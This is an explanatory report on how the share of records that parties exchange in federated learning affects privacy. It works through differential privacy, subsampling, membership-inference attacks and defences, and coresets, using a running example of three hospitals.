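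P(M(D) ∈ A) = (1 − f)·a + f·b

Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so this differs from a by at most f. The inequality therefore holds in both directions with ε = 0 and δ = f, and the release is (0, f)-differentially private. No smaller δ works, whatever the value of ε. If A is the set of all releases that contain Anna's record, its probability is f when she is in the data and 0 when she isn't, and multiplying 0 by e^ε still gives 0.

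Because ε is 0 here, δ measures all the risk. *Approximate Differential Privacy* (Wu, 2021) describes δ as the probability of a "total privacy failure" and recommends a value of about 2⁻²⁰, roughly one in a million, or ideally 2⁻¹²⁸. Course slides from the University of Toronto recommend a δ far below 1/n, where n is the number of people in the data, to rule out name and shame. For South, 1/n is 0.17%, and f = 5% is about thirty times that. South sends fn records on average, so keeping f below 1/n would mean sending less than one record on average, and no release large enough to help with training can meet the standard.

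The blogger Ted, in *Almost differential privacy*, gives a more extreme example, an algorithm that returns the entire database with probability δ and the number 42 otherwise. This algorithm is also (0, δ)-differentially private. With δ = 5%, South would have a 95% chance of exposing nobody and a 5% chance of exposing all 600 patients. Both this algorithm and name and shame expose 30 patients on average, but name and shame is practically certain to expose somebody.

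### How the release scores as an attack

An attacker who holds the release can flag every record that appears in it. On a balanced test, this flags a fraction f of the members and no non-members, so the attack accuracy is 0.5 + f/2. Nobody who sees only the release can do better, because the (0, f) guarantee limits the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate plus f.

The records missing from the release carry some information as well. Suppose East thinks it equally likely that a person is or isn't among South's patients, and then doesn't find that person's record. A member is missing with probability 1 − f and a non-member is always missing, so the chance of membership falls from one half to

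(1 − f)/(2 − f)

| f | Attack accuracy | South's patients exposed, on average | Chance of membership if missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% | 6 | 49.7% |
| 5% | 52.5% | 30 | 48.7% |
| 10% | 55% | 60 | 47.4% |
| 50% | 75% | 300 | 33.3% |
| 90% | 95% | 540 | 9.1% |

At f = 5%, East can name one South patient in twenty with certainty, even though its attack accuracy is only 52.5%, close to chance. The other 570 patients are hidden almost as well as before any sharing. At f = 90%, East can also be fairly sure that a person missing from the shared records was never South's patient.

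All this assumes that East can recognise the record, and that no other patient has an identical one. If South shared only sex and age band, dozens of patients would have the same row and nobody could tell whose it was. But a CT scan is unique, so anybody who has Anna's scan from another source can match it even if South has removed her name. Chaudhuri and Mishra's *When Random Sampling Preserves Privacy* studies a related practice, in which organisations such as the US Census anonymise their data and publish a small sample for others to analyse.

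### Why random sampling doesn't protect raw records

Small random samples have a reputation for protecting privacy, which comes from a theorem called privacy amplification by subsampling. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, credits its first explicit statement to a 2009 blog post by Smith, and notes that earlier work had used it implicitly. Take an (ε, δ)-differentially private computation and run it on a random sample that includes each record with probability f. With respect to the full data, the result is (ε′, δ′)-differentially private with

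ε′ = ln(1 + f(e^ε − 1)) and δ′ = fδ

For f = 5% and ε = 1, ε′ is ln(1 + 0.05 × 1.718), or about 0.08.

The proof starts from the same expression as before, (1 − f)·a + f·b, where a is now the probability that the noisy result falls in A when Anna is not in the sample, and b is the probability when she is. Because the computation is private, b is at most e^ε·a + δ. Substituting this gives the bound, (1 + f(e^ε − 1))·a + fδ. The opposite direction needs a similar step.

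Steinke also shows that the bound can't be improved, using an example that fits South well. East asks whether anybody in the sample has a rare mutation, and South answers truthfully with probability e/(e + 1), or 73.1%, which makes the answer private with ε = 1. If no patient has the mutation, East hears "yes" 26.9% of the time. If only Anna has it, East hears "yes" 29.2% of the time, because she is in the sample 5% of the time. The second probability is 1.086 times the first, which equals e to the power ε′. *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2018), by Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi, gives tight bounds for other ways of drawing the sample, such as picking a fixed number of records.

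The theorem requires that South run a noisy computation on the sample and that the sample stay secret, because part of the protection comes from the attacker not knowing whether Anna was in it. Handing over raw records meets neither condition, since East gets them without noise and can see whose they are. Copying records out unaltered is (0, 1)-differentially private, which is no guarantee, and putting those values into the theorem gives (0, f) again. Secrecy can also fail when there is noise. A server that picks the clients for each round knows who took part, so those clients get no amplification against the server.

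Attack accuracy hardly distinguishes the noisy result from the raw release. With ε′ = 0.08, no attack on the noisy result can exceed 52.1% accuracy, compared with 52.5% for the raw release at the same f. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker can identify at most 0.11% of the members from the noisy result and at least 5% from the raw release.

Even where amplification applies, sampling can reduce accuracy. To reach an overall ε of 1 from a 5% sample, South can run the noisy computation at ε = 3.57, so the standard noise on a count has a scale of 0.28 instead of 1. But estimating the full count means multiplying the sample's count by 20, which raises the scale to 5.6, and random sampling adds further error. *The Adverse Effects of Omitting Records in Differential Privacy* (Miranda-Pascual, Parra-Arnau and Strufe, 2026) compares noisy means, modes and clusterings with and without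 sampling at equal privacy, for sampling rates from 1% to 99%. Sampling gave worse results at almost every rate. In finding the most common age among 32,561 people, one method was wrong less than 18% of the time on the full data and more than 60% of the time at most sampling rates. A hospital that plans to release a noisy statistic will therefore usually get a more accurate result at the same level of privacy by computing it on all its records.

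### When several parties receive records

Zhao and colleagues use α for the portion of the common pool that each party receives. Lowering α may limit exposure less than it appears to, because different parties receive different records. If K parties each receive a random portion α, a pooled record reaches at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − α)^K, which is 99.9% for ten parties and α = 50%. How much of the pool is exposed depends mainly on how many recipients combine their records.

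| α | One curious party sees | Three colluding parties see | Ten colluding parties see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 89% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 99.9% |

Lowering α from 100% to 50% halves the share of the pool that one curious party sees, but if all ten parties collude, together they still see almost all of it. Keeping their combined share below a tenth would require an α of about 1%. Whoever assembles the pool sees all of it, regardless of α.

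Sharing records creates a risk even when parties don't collude, because each copy of a record can leak. If each of the ten parties has an independent 1% chance of a data breach, the chance that a breach exposes a given pooled record is about 4.9% at α = 50%, where five parties hold each pooled record on average.

Privacy against colluding clients also conflicts with accuracy. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, clients got more accurate models when each received half of a large pool than when each received all of a pool half that size. If the clients had filled the pools from their own data, a single curious client would have received 4,000 photographs either way, but all ten together would have received 4,000 from the smaller pool and about 7,992 from the larger one.

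Parties that send records directly to each other can reduce what their peers could collect by pooling records if they choose the sample only once. If a client in Jazi and Ben-Gal's scheme sent the same 20% to all five peers, instead of a fresh 20% to each, the peers would together hold only 20% of the records it samples from, not 67%. However, sending every peer the same records probably helps accuracy less.

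Repeated sharing has the same effect as extra recipients. If South sends East a fresh random 5% of its records in each of ten rounds, East ends up with about 40% of them (1 − 0.95¹⁰). In Yoshida and colleagues' Hybrid-FL, the server collects more records from the consenting phones in every round, and a phone drops out of the selection only when it has nothing left to upload. A consenting phone's shared fraction can therefore reach 100%, while phones that refuse stay at 0%.

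### Choosing which records to share

If the parties choose records at random, every patient has the same risk f of having their record shared, and the shared records resemble the rest on average. They could instead share records that seem safer, but most ways of picking them have drawbacks.

Public records are the easiest case because they expose none of the parties' own patients. Yoshida and colleagues object that suitable public data may not exist and that people may refuse to store unknown data on their devices.

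Records from people who consent are the next best option, and Hybrid-FL depends on them. But the people who consent may differ from those who don't. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of 600 patients have cancer that has spread, and that 20% of these agree to share their records, compared with 40% of the others. Then 60 of the 180 patients in the shared set have cancer that has spread, which is a third instead of half. Yoshida and colleagues choose the consenting phones at random in their simulation, so their accuracy gains don't reflect this kind of bias.

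The server can correct the mix by requesting particular classes, as it does in one version of Hybrid-FL, but then patients no longer face equal risk. If 80% of South's 600 patients have spread cancer and South sends 75 records of each kind, it exposes 16% of the 480 patients with spread cancer and 63% of the 120 without, so the rarer group faces four times the risk. The phones in Hybrid-FL also have to report how much data they hold in each class before the server chooses, which for a hospital would mean reporting how many patients have each diagnosis.

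Holding back the most sensitive records, as in the suppression that Pejó and colleagues study, does not protect the other records, and a record's absence can itself reveal sensitive information. Suppose 30 of South's 600 patients have HIV, and South shares everybody else's records. East knows from a referral that Anna is a South patient, doesn't find her record, and so learns that she has HIV. If South shares a random half of the other 570, Anna's absence still raises the probability that she has HIV from 5% to 9.5% (30 out of 315 missing patients). If South instead shared a random half of all 600, the probability would stay at 5%. Selective withholding also leaves East with no South patients with HIV to train on, so its model may do worse on those patients.

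Miranda-Pascual and colleagues analyzed how omitting selected records before a noisy, differentially private computation affects its privacy guarantee. A rule that doesn't depend on the data, such as removing everybody over 100, leaves the guarantee at least as strong as before. A rule that removes the records farthest from all the others can destroy it completely, because adding one person may change which other people get removed. They also tried a rule that deletes records at random but is more likely to delete unusual ones. For a computation with ε = 1 and deletion probabilities between 40% and 60%, their formula gives an ε of about 1.04, slightly worse than deleting nothing, whereas deleting each record with probability 50% gives 0.62.

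A raw release has no such guarantee to lose, but the problem in the HIV example has the same cause, since whether a record is missing depends on what is in it. South can avoid this by drawing at random from all its patients. If it wants to exclude some, it can use a criterion that East could check without seeing any records, such as the year of treatment, so that East learns nothing new from a record's absence.

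## How the shared fraction changes leakage about the records a party keeps

If South shares a random 300 of its 600 records, the other 300 can still leak through the joint model or through the updates South sends in each round. Sharing can raise or lower that risk, depending mostly on whether it adds new records to training and how many of the training records the attacker already has.

### Overfitting sets a minimum

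Yeom and colleagues turned the link between overfitting and leakage into a formula. They assume that the model's loss on any record lies between 0 and some constant B. The attacker queries the model on a record, computes the loss and guesses "non-member" with probability loss/B. For new records, the average probability of that guess is L_new/B, where L_new is the model's average loss on new records. For training records it is L_train/B. The attack's membership advantage is the difference between the two:

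advantage = (L_new − L_train)/B

The numerator is the generalization gap, averaged over possible training sets. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, B is 1 and the attacker guesses "member" whenever the model is right. Suppose South's own model correctly classifies 95% of its training scans and 75% of new ones. The advantage is then 0.20, and the attack accuracy is 60%. If the joint model correctly classifies 88% and 82%, the advantage drops to 0.06 and the attack accuracy to 53%.

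Models that predict a number, such as months of survival, behave similarly. If the errors are normally distributed, the advantage depends only on the ratio of the typical error on new records to the typical error on training records. A ratio of 2 gives an advantage of about 0.32, and a ratio of 1.1 gives about 0.05.

The gap also measures how much a model depends on single records. On average, it equals the rise in a record's loss when the model is retrained with a different record in its place. One swap probably changes a model trained on South's 600 records more than a joint model trained on 3,000, which is the basic reason to expect more data to lower the risk.

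This attack is crude, so the gap is only a lower bound on the leakage. A stronger attacker, or one who sees more than the finished model, can infer membership far more accurately.

### What a server learns from every update

A server that receives each party's update separately can compare the parties with each other. Zhu, Li and colleagues, in *FedMIA*, presented an attack of this kind in 2025. The server follows the protocol and only analyses what it receives. To test whether a photograph belongs to one client's training data, it does the following in every round:

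1. It computes the gradient that this photograph alone would produce in the joint model, and measures how closely each client's update points in the same direction.
2. It fits a normal distribution to the similarities of the other clients, leaving out extremely high values. The clients hold different records, so at most one of the others can have trained on the photograph, and the distribution shows what an update looks like without it.
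3. It calculates where the target client's similarity falls in that distribution, as a number between 0 and 1.

The server averages these numbers over all rounds and guesses "member" if the average is above a threshold. A second version of the attack uses the loss on the photograph instead of the direction of the gradient.

The main experiments used ten clients and 300 rounds. The results below are for CIFAR-100 and show the percentage of members that each attack identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Skew is how much the clients' class mixes differ.

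| Skew between clients | Loss threshold, AlexNet | FedMIA, AlexNet | Loss threshold, ResNet18 | FedMIA, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 67.0% | 0.4% | 68.7% |
| Mild | 0.2% | 66.8% | 0.3% | 70.7% |
| Moderate | 0.7% | 83.1% | 0.6% | 81.0% |
| Strong | 1.5% | 98.4% | 2.9% | 98.9% |

With no skew, the loss threshold identifies about one member in 300 to 500, and FedMIA identifies two in three. On a set of skin-disease images, FedMIA found 62% of members with one network and 32% with the other. The result also depends heavily on the length of training. *United We Defend* reports that the same attack found only 12% of members on CIFAR-100 with ResNet18 after 100 rounds of training, rather than 300.

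Zhu and colleagues also found that the attack became stronger when clients made more passes over their data in each round, and when there were more clients, which gave the server more updates to compare. With three hospitals, the server would have only two other updates to compare with each hospital's, so the attack would probably be weaker. Giving each client more photographs didn't weaken the attack, and with AlexNet it made the attack noticeably stronger. So a hospital can't count on a larger local dataset to hide its patients from a server that sees its updates.

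The effect of skew matters more for sharing, because a shared pool makes the parties' class mixes more alike. If skew drives the extra leakage, a pool that removes the skew should lower the risk for kept records. Zhu and colleagues didn't test pools, so this is an inference. Part of the high score under strong skew also arises because, when a client holds only a few classes, the label alone is enough to rule out most photographs from other classes.

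FedMIA needs each client's update separately, so secure aggregation blocks it. Zhu and colleagues mention this, but they see the computation and communication that secure aggregation requires as an obstacle in practice.

### When more data dilutes a record

Sharing can dilute the influence of the records South keeps by giving the model a larger or more varied training set, but it often doesn't enlarge the training set. In plain federated learning, the joint model already trains on all 3,000 records, so sending 300 of South's records to East adds no new patients. The training set grows only if the hospitals would otherwise have trained alone or withheld records, or if the shared pool comes from outside.

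Copying gives shared records extra weight, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Suppose each hospital puts a random tenth of its records into a pool, and all three train on the whole pool of 300. The 2,700 kept records are used once each and the 300 pooled records three times each, for a total of 3,600. Under federated averaging, a kept record has a weight of about 1/3,600 instead of 1/3,000. A pooled record has a weight of about 1/1,200, which is 2.5 times as much as before. In general, if K parties each share a fraction f with all the others, the weight of a kept record is divided by 1 + (K − 1)f, and the weight of a shared record is multiplied by K/(1 + (K − 1)f).

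The recipients already have the pooled records, but an outsider who attacks the finished model doesn't. The model will probably leak more about patients whose records it trains on more often, and this effect is strongest for small pools. At f = 1%, each pooled record in the three-hospital case counts almost three times as much in training as it did before sharing.

More varied data also seems to reduce leakage. In *Data and Model Dependencies of Membership Inference Attacks*, Tonni, Vatsalan and colleagues (2020) ran Shokri and colleagues' attack on shopping records, Texas hospital records and a third dataset of 48,842 people. The attack was less accurate when the values of each feature in the training data were more evenly spread (higher entropy) and when the two classes were better balanced. They also cite an earlier finding that models with more classes leak more. In a dataset of fixed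 size, more classes means fewer examples of each, so the number of examples per class may matter as well as the total.

With secure aggregation, other parties provide cover too. Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, derived an upper limit on how much the summed update reveals about one party's update in a single round. If N parties each compute a gradient on a batch of B records, the limit is

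r·C/((N − 1)B) + (r/2)·log(N/(N − 1))

where C is a constant and r is the rank of the gradients' covariance matrix, roughly the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary. Both terms shrink roughly in proportion to 1/N. Going from three parties to 20 makes them about nine and eight times smaller. The leakage also grows with the number of rounds, because the server sees a new sum each time. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with 20 parties, the leakage was below 5% of the information in a batch.

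N is the number of parties, so the formula gives South a reason to join a larger group but no reason to share its records after joining. The formula also assumes that all parties draw their data from the same distribution, and it measures information in general, not the success of a membership attack.

### Adding public data to private cohorts

The most direct measurement of dilution uses public records to enlarge the training set. *FPLIER* (Malpetti, Berchtold and colleagues, 2026) uses gene-expression data, which show the activity of several thousand genes in a tissue sample. Its federated method summarises each sample by a much smaller number of patterns, some of which correspond to known biological processes. The simulated hospitals keep their samples, and secure aggregation gives the server only sums over all of them.

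The experiments use two groups of hospitals. The kidney group has three cohorts with different kidney cancers (618, 323 and 91 samples) and can draw on 10,316 public samples from other cancers. The second group, called MultiPLIER after an earlier study, has four cohorts from research on leukaemia and sepsis (430, 400, 129 and 83 samples) and can draw on 35,990 public samples. The server divides the public samples among the hospitals without overlap. Each hospital holds out a random tenth of its private and public samples and trains on the rest. The held-out private samples serve as non-members in the attacks.

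The experiments used between 0% and 100% of the available public data. This percentage is separate from the shared fraction f, which is 0 throughout because no hospital shares any private records.

**The server's attack.** To start the training, the server needs the matrix YYᵀ, where Y is a table of all the training samples with one row per gene and one column per sample. YYᵀ shows how the activity of every pair of genes varies together. The server can compute from it all the directions in which the training samples vary, even though it doesn't contain individual samples. The server then splits a candidate sample into the part along these directions and a remainder, which should be shorter for training samples.

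For example, with only three genes, each sample is a point in three-dimensional space. All combinations of two training samples lie in a plane through the origin, which the server can find from YYᵀ. The training samples lie in this plane, so their remainder is zero, but a new patient's sample almost certainly lies outside it. If the hospitals add a third training sample, the three together span the whole space, so every sample has a remainder of zero and the attack can't distinguish training samples from new ones.

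The same happens with thousands of genes. The rank, or number of independent directions, is usually the smaller of n, the number of training samples, and d, the number of genes. When n/d is below 1, new samples have a remainder and training samples don't, but when n/d is above 1, neither has one.

| Public data used | n, kidney | n/d with 2,000 genes | n/d with 18,113 genes | n, MultiPLIER | n/d with 6,574 genes |
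|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 927 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 937 | 0.14 |
| 1% | 1,020 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 1,261 | 0.19 |
| 5% | 1,392 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 2,556 | 0.39 |
| 10% | 1,857 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 4,176 | 0.64 |
| 15% | 2,322 | 1.16 | 0.13 | 5,796 | 0.88 |
| 20% | 2,784 | 1.39 | 0.15 | 7,416 | 1.13 |
| 50% | 5,570 | 2.79 | 0.31 | 17,132 | 2.61 |
| 100% | 10,211 | 5.11 | 0.56 | 33,327 | 5.07 |

The server's attack had an AUROC close to 1 when n/d was below 1, and the AUROC fell quickly to about 0.5 once n/d exceeded 1. With the 2,000 most variable genes, n/d passed 1 at between 10% and 15% of the public data for the kidney group and between 15% and 20% for MultiPLIER. With all 18,113 genes, n/d stayed below 1 for the kidney group, and the attack worked at every fraction of public data. Reaching 1 would have taken about 19,100 public samples, almost twice the number available.

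The percentages look small because the public collections are so large. By interpolation, n equals d when there are about 1.2 times as many public samples as private ones in the kidney group, and about six times as many in MultiPLIER. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, these are pool sizes of roughly 120% and 600%, far above the 10% that recovered most of the accuracy on photographs. Because the drop is sudden, adding public data gives almost no protection against this attack until there is enough of it. With 10% of the public collection, the kidney group with 2,000 genes had doubled its training set and was still almost fully exposed.

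Malpetti and colleagues found no significant difference in quality between the federated models and models trained on the same data in one place. That comparison doesn't show how much quality the kidney group loses by dropping about 16,000 genes.

**Attacks on the released model.** An outsider can't see YYᵀ, but can run a sample through the released model and check how well it is reconstructed. Malpetti and colleagues scored each sample by the rank correlation between the original and the reconstruction. This attack was weaker than the server's when n/d was low, and its success declined more gradually as the hospitals added public data. The results also varied more between hospitals. The smallest cohorts had eight or nine held-out samples, which gives the AUROC a standard error of about 0.11.

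For two of the four MultiPLIER hospitals, the AUROC stayed almost flat as n/d increased. One of them had about 40 held-out samples, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and Malpetti and colleagues saw the same pattern with a different random split. They suggest the model may represent some hospitals' samples in finer detail than others', so that it still separates training samples from held-out ones, but they haven't confirmed this. Each hospital can run the same test on its own samples before the model is released and ask the group to block the release if the AUROC is too high.

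### Records the attacker already knows

Public samples hide private ones from the server only if the server can't remove the public ones. Malpetti and colleagues point out that a server that knew exactly which public samples the hospitals had trained on could subtract those samples' contribution from YYᵀ. Only the private samples' contribution would remain, and it has a much lower rank. To prevent this, each hospital keeps its held-out tenth secret, so the server can't do the subtraction exactly.

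Linear algebra suggests that hiding which public samples the hospitals held out helps less than expected. In the kidney group with 2,000 genes and 15% of the public data, the ordinary attack fails. The server distributed 1,547 public samples, of which the hospitals trained on 1,395 and held out 152. If the server subtracts all 1,547, the result involves only the 927 private training samples and the 152 held-out public ones, which together span at most 1,079 of the 2,000 dimensions. Every private training sample lies in that span and a new patient's sample almost certainly doesn't, so the attack should work again. Even with 100% of the public data, the samples left after the subtraction span at most 1,959 dimensions. This is a theoretical argument, and rounding in the secure aggregation could blur the result, but it suggests that public data offers little protection against a server that distributed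 it.

Colluding hospitals can also subtract their own samples. With 15% of the public data, no kidney hospital trains on more than about 1,020 samples, so any two that cooperate with the server can expose the third. Malpetti and colleagues calculate that with all the public data and either 2,000 genes in the kidney group or 6,574 in MultiPLIER, each hospital has enough samples of its own to withstand this attack.

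The same reasoning applies to shared records, so a larger f can make the kept records less safe. Suppose North, East and South use this method with 2,000 genes, and East also runs the server. The training set has 3,000 records, so n/d is 1.5. East can subtract its own 900 records, which leaves 2,100 and lowers n/d to 1.05, just enough to defeat the attack. If North and South each send East half of their records, East can subtract those too, which leaves 1,050 unknown records and an n/d of 0.53. East should then be able to identify nearly all the patients whose records North and South kept. In this example, sharing slightly less than 5% would bring n/d down to 1.

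Neural networks don't give the server a matrix like YYᵀ, so the effect is probably less abrupt for the lymph-node model. But East can still use South's shared records to build a better attack. Tonni and colleagues found that attack accuracy rises with the size of the attacker's shadow dataset, the records used to train imitation models. South's shared records would be very good shadow data because they come from the same scanners and the same kind of patients as the records South kept. East can train an imitation model on half of the 300 records it received and use the other half as known non-members.

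At f = 5%, East would have only 30 records for this, compared with 300 at f = 50%, so the advantage probably grows with f. Tonni and colleagues varied the size of the shadow dataset, not the shared fraction, so their results don't show how quickly the advantage grows or whether it outweighs the benefit of a better-fitted model.

### Does a party that contributes more leak more?

A hospital might worry that the more its data improve the joint model, the easier its patients are to identify. El Mestari, Zuziak and colleagues tested this in *Can Contributing More Put You at a Higher Leakage Risk?* (2025). They measured each party's contribution by its Shapley value, which is the improvement in accuracy it brings when it joins a group of other parties, averaged over all possible groups.

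El Mestari and colleagues trained models on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10 and medical images of tissue, with five or eight clients and three ways of dividing the data. In every round, they calculated each client's Shapley value and the true-positive rate of a membership attack on its data. They then tested whether the two rose and fell together during training. Without differential privacy, the rank correlation was significant in 45 of the 78 tests. The researchers had required 95% of the tests to be significant, so they concluded there was no consistent relationship.

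That requirement is unusually strict. If there were no relationship, about four of the 78 tests would be significant by chance, but 45 were. However, Shapley values and leakage both tend to stabilize as training converges, which can produce correlations on its own, as El Mestari and colleagues acknowledge. The mixed direction of the correlations is a better reason to doubt a general rule. Of the 45 significant correlations, 29 were positive and 16 negative, so a high Shapley value went with more leakage for some clients and less for others.

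When some clients used differential privacy, 62 of the 78 tests were significant. This figure is less reliable because the published correlations for CIFAR-10 are identical with and without differential privacy, which suggests a copying error.

A more basic limitation for a hospital choosing f is that the study compares different rounds for the same client, not clients that contribute different amounts of data. In the moderately skewed split, all the clients had the same number of records. The results give an attacker little reason to use Shapley values to pick a target, but they don't show whether South would face a greater risk if it trained on 600 records instead of 300.

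### Training on each record less often

A party can also protect its kept records by using them in fewer rounds. *United We Defend* proposes CoFedMID, a defence in which some clients form a coalition. In each round, a coordinator assigns every member a subset of the classes, and the member trains only on its records from those classes. The subsets overlap as little as possible but together cover all the classes. On CIFAR-100, each member starts with 50 of the 100 classes and ends with 20. From the tenth round on, members bring back the left-out records that help the model most, and they discourage the model from becoming too confident about these records. Members also add noise that cancels out when the server averages their updates.

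Here the fraction w is withheld only temporarily. A member leaves out between half and four fifths of the classes in each round, but the classes change between rounds, so few records stay out permanently. Most records took part about half as often as in ordinary training.

The main test used ten clients, 100 rounds and ResNet18 on CIFAR-100. SeqMIA is another attack that follows a record through the rounds. True-positive rates are measured at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

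| | No defence | Two clients defend | Five clients defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedMIA, AUROC | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| FedMIA, true-positive rate | 12.4% | 3.1% | 0.5% |
| SeqMIA, AUROC | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| SeqMIA, true-positive rate | 10.6% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Model accuracy | 46% | 45% | 43% |

Leaving out classes accounts for most of the protection. With five clients defending, this alone brought FedMIA's AUROC down to 0.51 and lowered accuracy by four points, or seven on CIFAR-10. When members always trained on the smallest number of classes, the AUROC was 0.51 and accuracy fell by six points, compared with 0.56 and one point when they used the largest number. Together with Zhu and colleagues' finding that more passes over the data strengthen the attack, these results are good evidence that a model leaks less about records it trains on less often. They also support the concern about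 pooled records, which several parties train on in every round.

The defence is weaker against an attacker who knows which clients belong to the coalition, because the attacker can combine their updates to remove the noise and then attack the resulting model. On CIFAR-100 with two defending clients, FedMIA had an AUROC of 0.56 against this combined model, compared with 0.68 without the defence. But its true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives was 5.5% with the defence and 1.5% without it. So the defence made the attack less effective overall, but the attacker could confidently identify more of the training records.

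CoFedMID would also be hard to use for the lymph-node model, which has only two classes. If South left out one class in a round, it would train only on patients whose cancer had spread or only on those whose cancer hadn't, and its model would drift as far from the others as the models of Zhao and colleagues' one-class clients did. South could instead leave out a random half of its records in each round, which would keep its class mix the same and still halve how often the model trains on each patient.

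## Sharing summaries, predictions or partial updates instead of records

South can also keep its patients' records and send the other hospitals something computed from them, such as a coreset, its model's predictions on public scans, or part of each model update. The shared fraction f is then zero or close to it, however much South sends, so measuring how much South reveals requires other quantities.

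| What the parties share | What takes the place of f | Example for South |
|---|---|---|
| A coreset | Its size relative to the data, and how many of its points are real records | 300 points for 600 patients, 20 of them real records |
| Predictions on public examples | The number of examples each party labels, and the number of rounds | Predictions for 5,000 public scans in every round |
| Synthetic records | The number of generated records relative to real ones | 600 generated scans |
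| Part of each update | The share of gradients, or the choice of layers | 10% of the gradients, or every layer except the last |

Summaries, predictions and partial updates have no equivalent value of f. For example, a coreset half the size of South's data is not the same as f = 50%, because most of the coreset's points are averages of several patients' records.

### Building a coreset and attacking it

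Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Sharing Models or Coresets*, compared the membership leakage of coresets and federated learning. Their coresets rely on k-means, a method that places k centres among the records so that the squared distances from each record to its nearest centre add up to as little as possible. Each centre is the average of the records closest to it. The parties and the server build the coreset in three steps:

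1. Each party runs k-means for several values of k and reports the total squared distances to the server.
2. The server uses these totals to decide how many centres and how many real records each party should supply.
3. Each party sends its centres, plus real records that it draws at random with probability proportional to their squared distance from the nearest centre.

The last step exposes unusual people most. If one patient's record is twice as far from the nearest centre as another's, it is four times as likely to be sent. In a plain random sample, every record is equally likely to be sent.

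The attacker eavesdrops on all messages. It calculates the distance from a record to every centre, and a neural network learns to tell members from non-members by these distances. Lu and colleagues assumed that the attacker can train this network on many records whose membership it already knows, including the real records in the coreset. For federated learning, they made the same assumption and used an existing attack on the models that the parties exchange. The attacker sees each party's model after every pass over the data, and the attack uses the models from five of these passes.

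In the experiments, two parties each held half the training data. The Locations dataset records which of 446 places in Bangkok each of 5,010 people visited, and the model predicts which of 30 types a person belongs to. Lu and colleagues trained on 3,000 people and tested the attack on 250 members and 250 non-members. Purchase100 records which of 600 products each of 197,324 shoppers bought, and the model predicts which of 100 purchasing styles a shopper has. For this dataset, Lu and colleagues trained on 30,000 people and tested the attack on 2,000 members and 2,000 non-members.

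To compare the methods at similar model accuracy, they stopped federated learning early.

| Method | Model accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Locations** | | |
| Coreset of 1,500 points | 65.0% | 55% |
| Coreset of 1,500 points, centres only | 64.5% | 54.4% |
| Federated learning, 33 passes | 65.9% | 57.4% |
| Coreset of 3,000 points | 70% | 100% |
| Federated learning, 100 passes | 70% | 73.8% |
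| **Purchase100** | | |
| Coreset of 15,000 points | 78.4% | 51% |
| Federated learning, 30 passes | 79.8% | 59.8% |
| Coreset of 15,000 points, centres only | 75.0% | 51.9% |
| Federated learning, 20 passes | 75.1% | 55.4% |
| Coreset of 30,000 points | 83.4% | 100% |
| Federated learning, 100 passes | 83.4% | 72.0% |

A coreset needed to be almost as large as the training data to match the accuracy of training on all the records. A coreset that large is essentially the training data, so the attack accuracy is 100%. Lu and colleagues conclude that federated learning protects privacy better when the parties need the best possible model. If they can accept a slightly worse one, a coreset gives comparable or better privacy with much less communication. On Purchase100, the half-size coreset required the parties to send 9 million numbers, compared with 158 million for 30 passes of federated learning.

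### Does the half-size coreset leak less?

On Locations, attack accuracy differs by 2.4 points between the half-size coreset and federated learning, which is too small a difference to mean anything. With 500 test records, each attack accuracy has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 3.1 points. Lu and colleagues also tried two designs for the attacker's network and reported the more successful one. The other scored 51.6%.

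On Purchase100, the test had 4,000 records and the difference was 8.8 points, far too large to be noise. But the 51% covers only people whose records were not in the coreset. The coreset also contained 5,000 real records, a sixth of the training data, and an eavesdropper knows that those people are members. If the attack is right about 51% of members and 51% of non-members, and the attacker also flags the 5,000 real records, it finds 1/6 + 5/6 × 0.51 = 59.2% of all members and wrongly flags 49% of non-members, so its accuracy is about 55%.

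The attacker could do better by ignoring the distances and flagging only the 5,000 real records. Its accuracy would then be 0.5 + 1/12 = 58.3%, only 1.5 percentage points below that of the attack on federated learning, and it would find 16.7% of the members with no false positives. Lu and colleagues did not report how many members the attack on federated learning finds at a low false-positive rate, so their results don't show which method is safer by that measure.

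The Locations coreset contained only 100 real records, or 3.3% of the training data. Counting them raises the attack accuracy from 55% to about 56%. For South, a half-size coreset would include about 20 real patients with the Locations mix and 100 with the Purchase100 mix.

The coresets made only of centres avoid this problem. On Purchase100, the attack accuracy was 3.5 points lower than for federated learning at the same model accuracy, a gap of about three standard errors. This is better evidence for coresets, but the coreset model was 8.4 points less accurate than one trained on all the data. On Locations, the difference in attack accuracy was again too small to distinguish from noise.

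Even centres can expose people when there are many of them relative to the number of records. In both centres-only experiments, each party had twice as many records as centres, so an average centre summarised two people. A centre with only one person in its group is an exact copy of that person's record. The attacker can recognise such copies because every feature in these datasets is 0 or 1. An average of different records always has at least one value between 0 and 1, so a centre with only zeros and ones must be a real record. When a centre averages two people, its zeros and ones are the values they share.

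Lu and colleagues write that centres don't directly reveal any training data, but a centre that stands for only one person is a copy of that person's record. Their attack may have missed these copies, because the network would have to learn that a single distance of exactly zero, out of 1,500 or 15,000, identifies a member. They don't say how many centres stood for one person, so it's hard to tell how much the attack results of 51.9% and 54.4% understate the risk.

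These experiments also show little about how leakage changes with coreset size, because they cover only half-size and full-size coresets. But the real records in a coreset leak as any released records do, so if they make up a share r of the training data, attack accuracy is at least 0.5 + r/2.

### Labelling public examples

In federated distillation, the parties share predictions instead of model parameters. They need a set of public examples, such as scans that anyone can download. In each round, every party trains its model on its own records and sends the server its predictions for the public examples. The server combines these predictions, and each party trains its model to match the result. The parties learn from one another without seeing each other's records or models.

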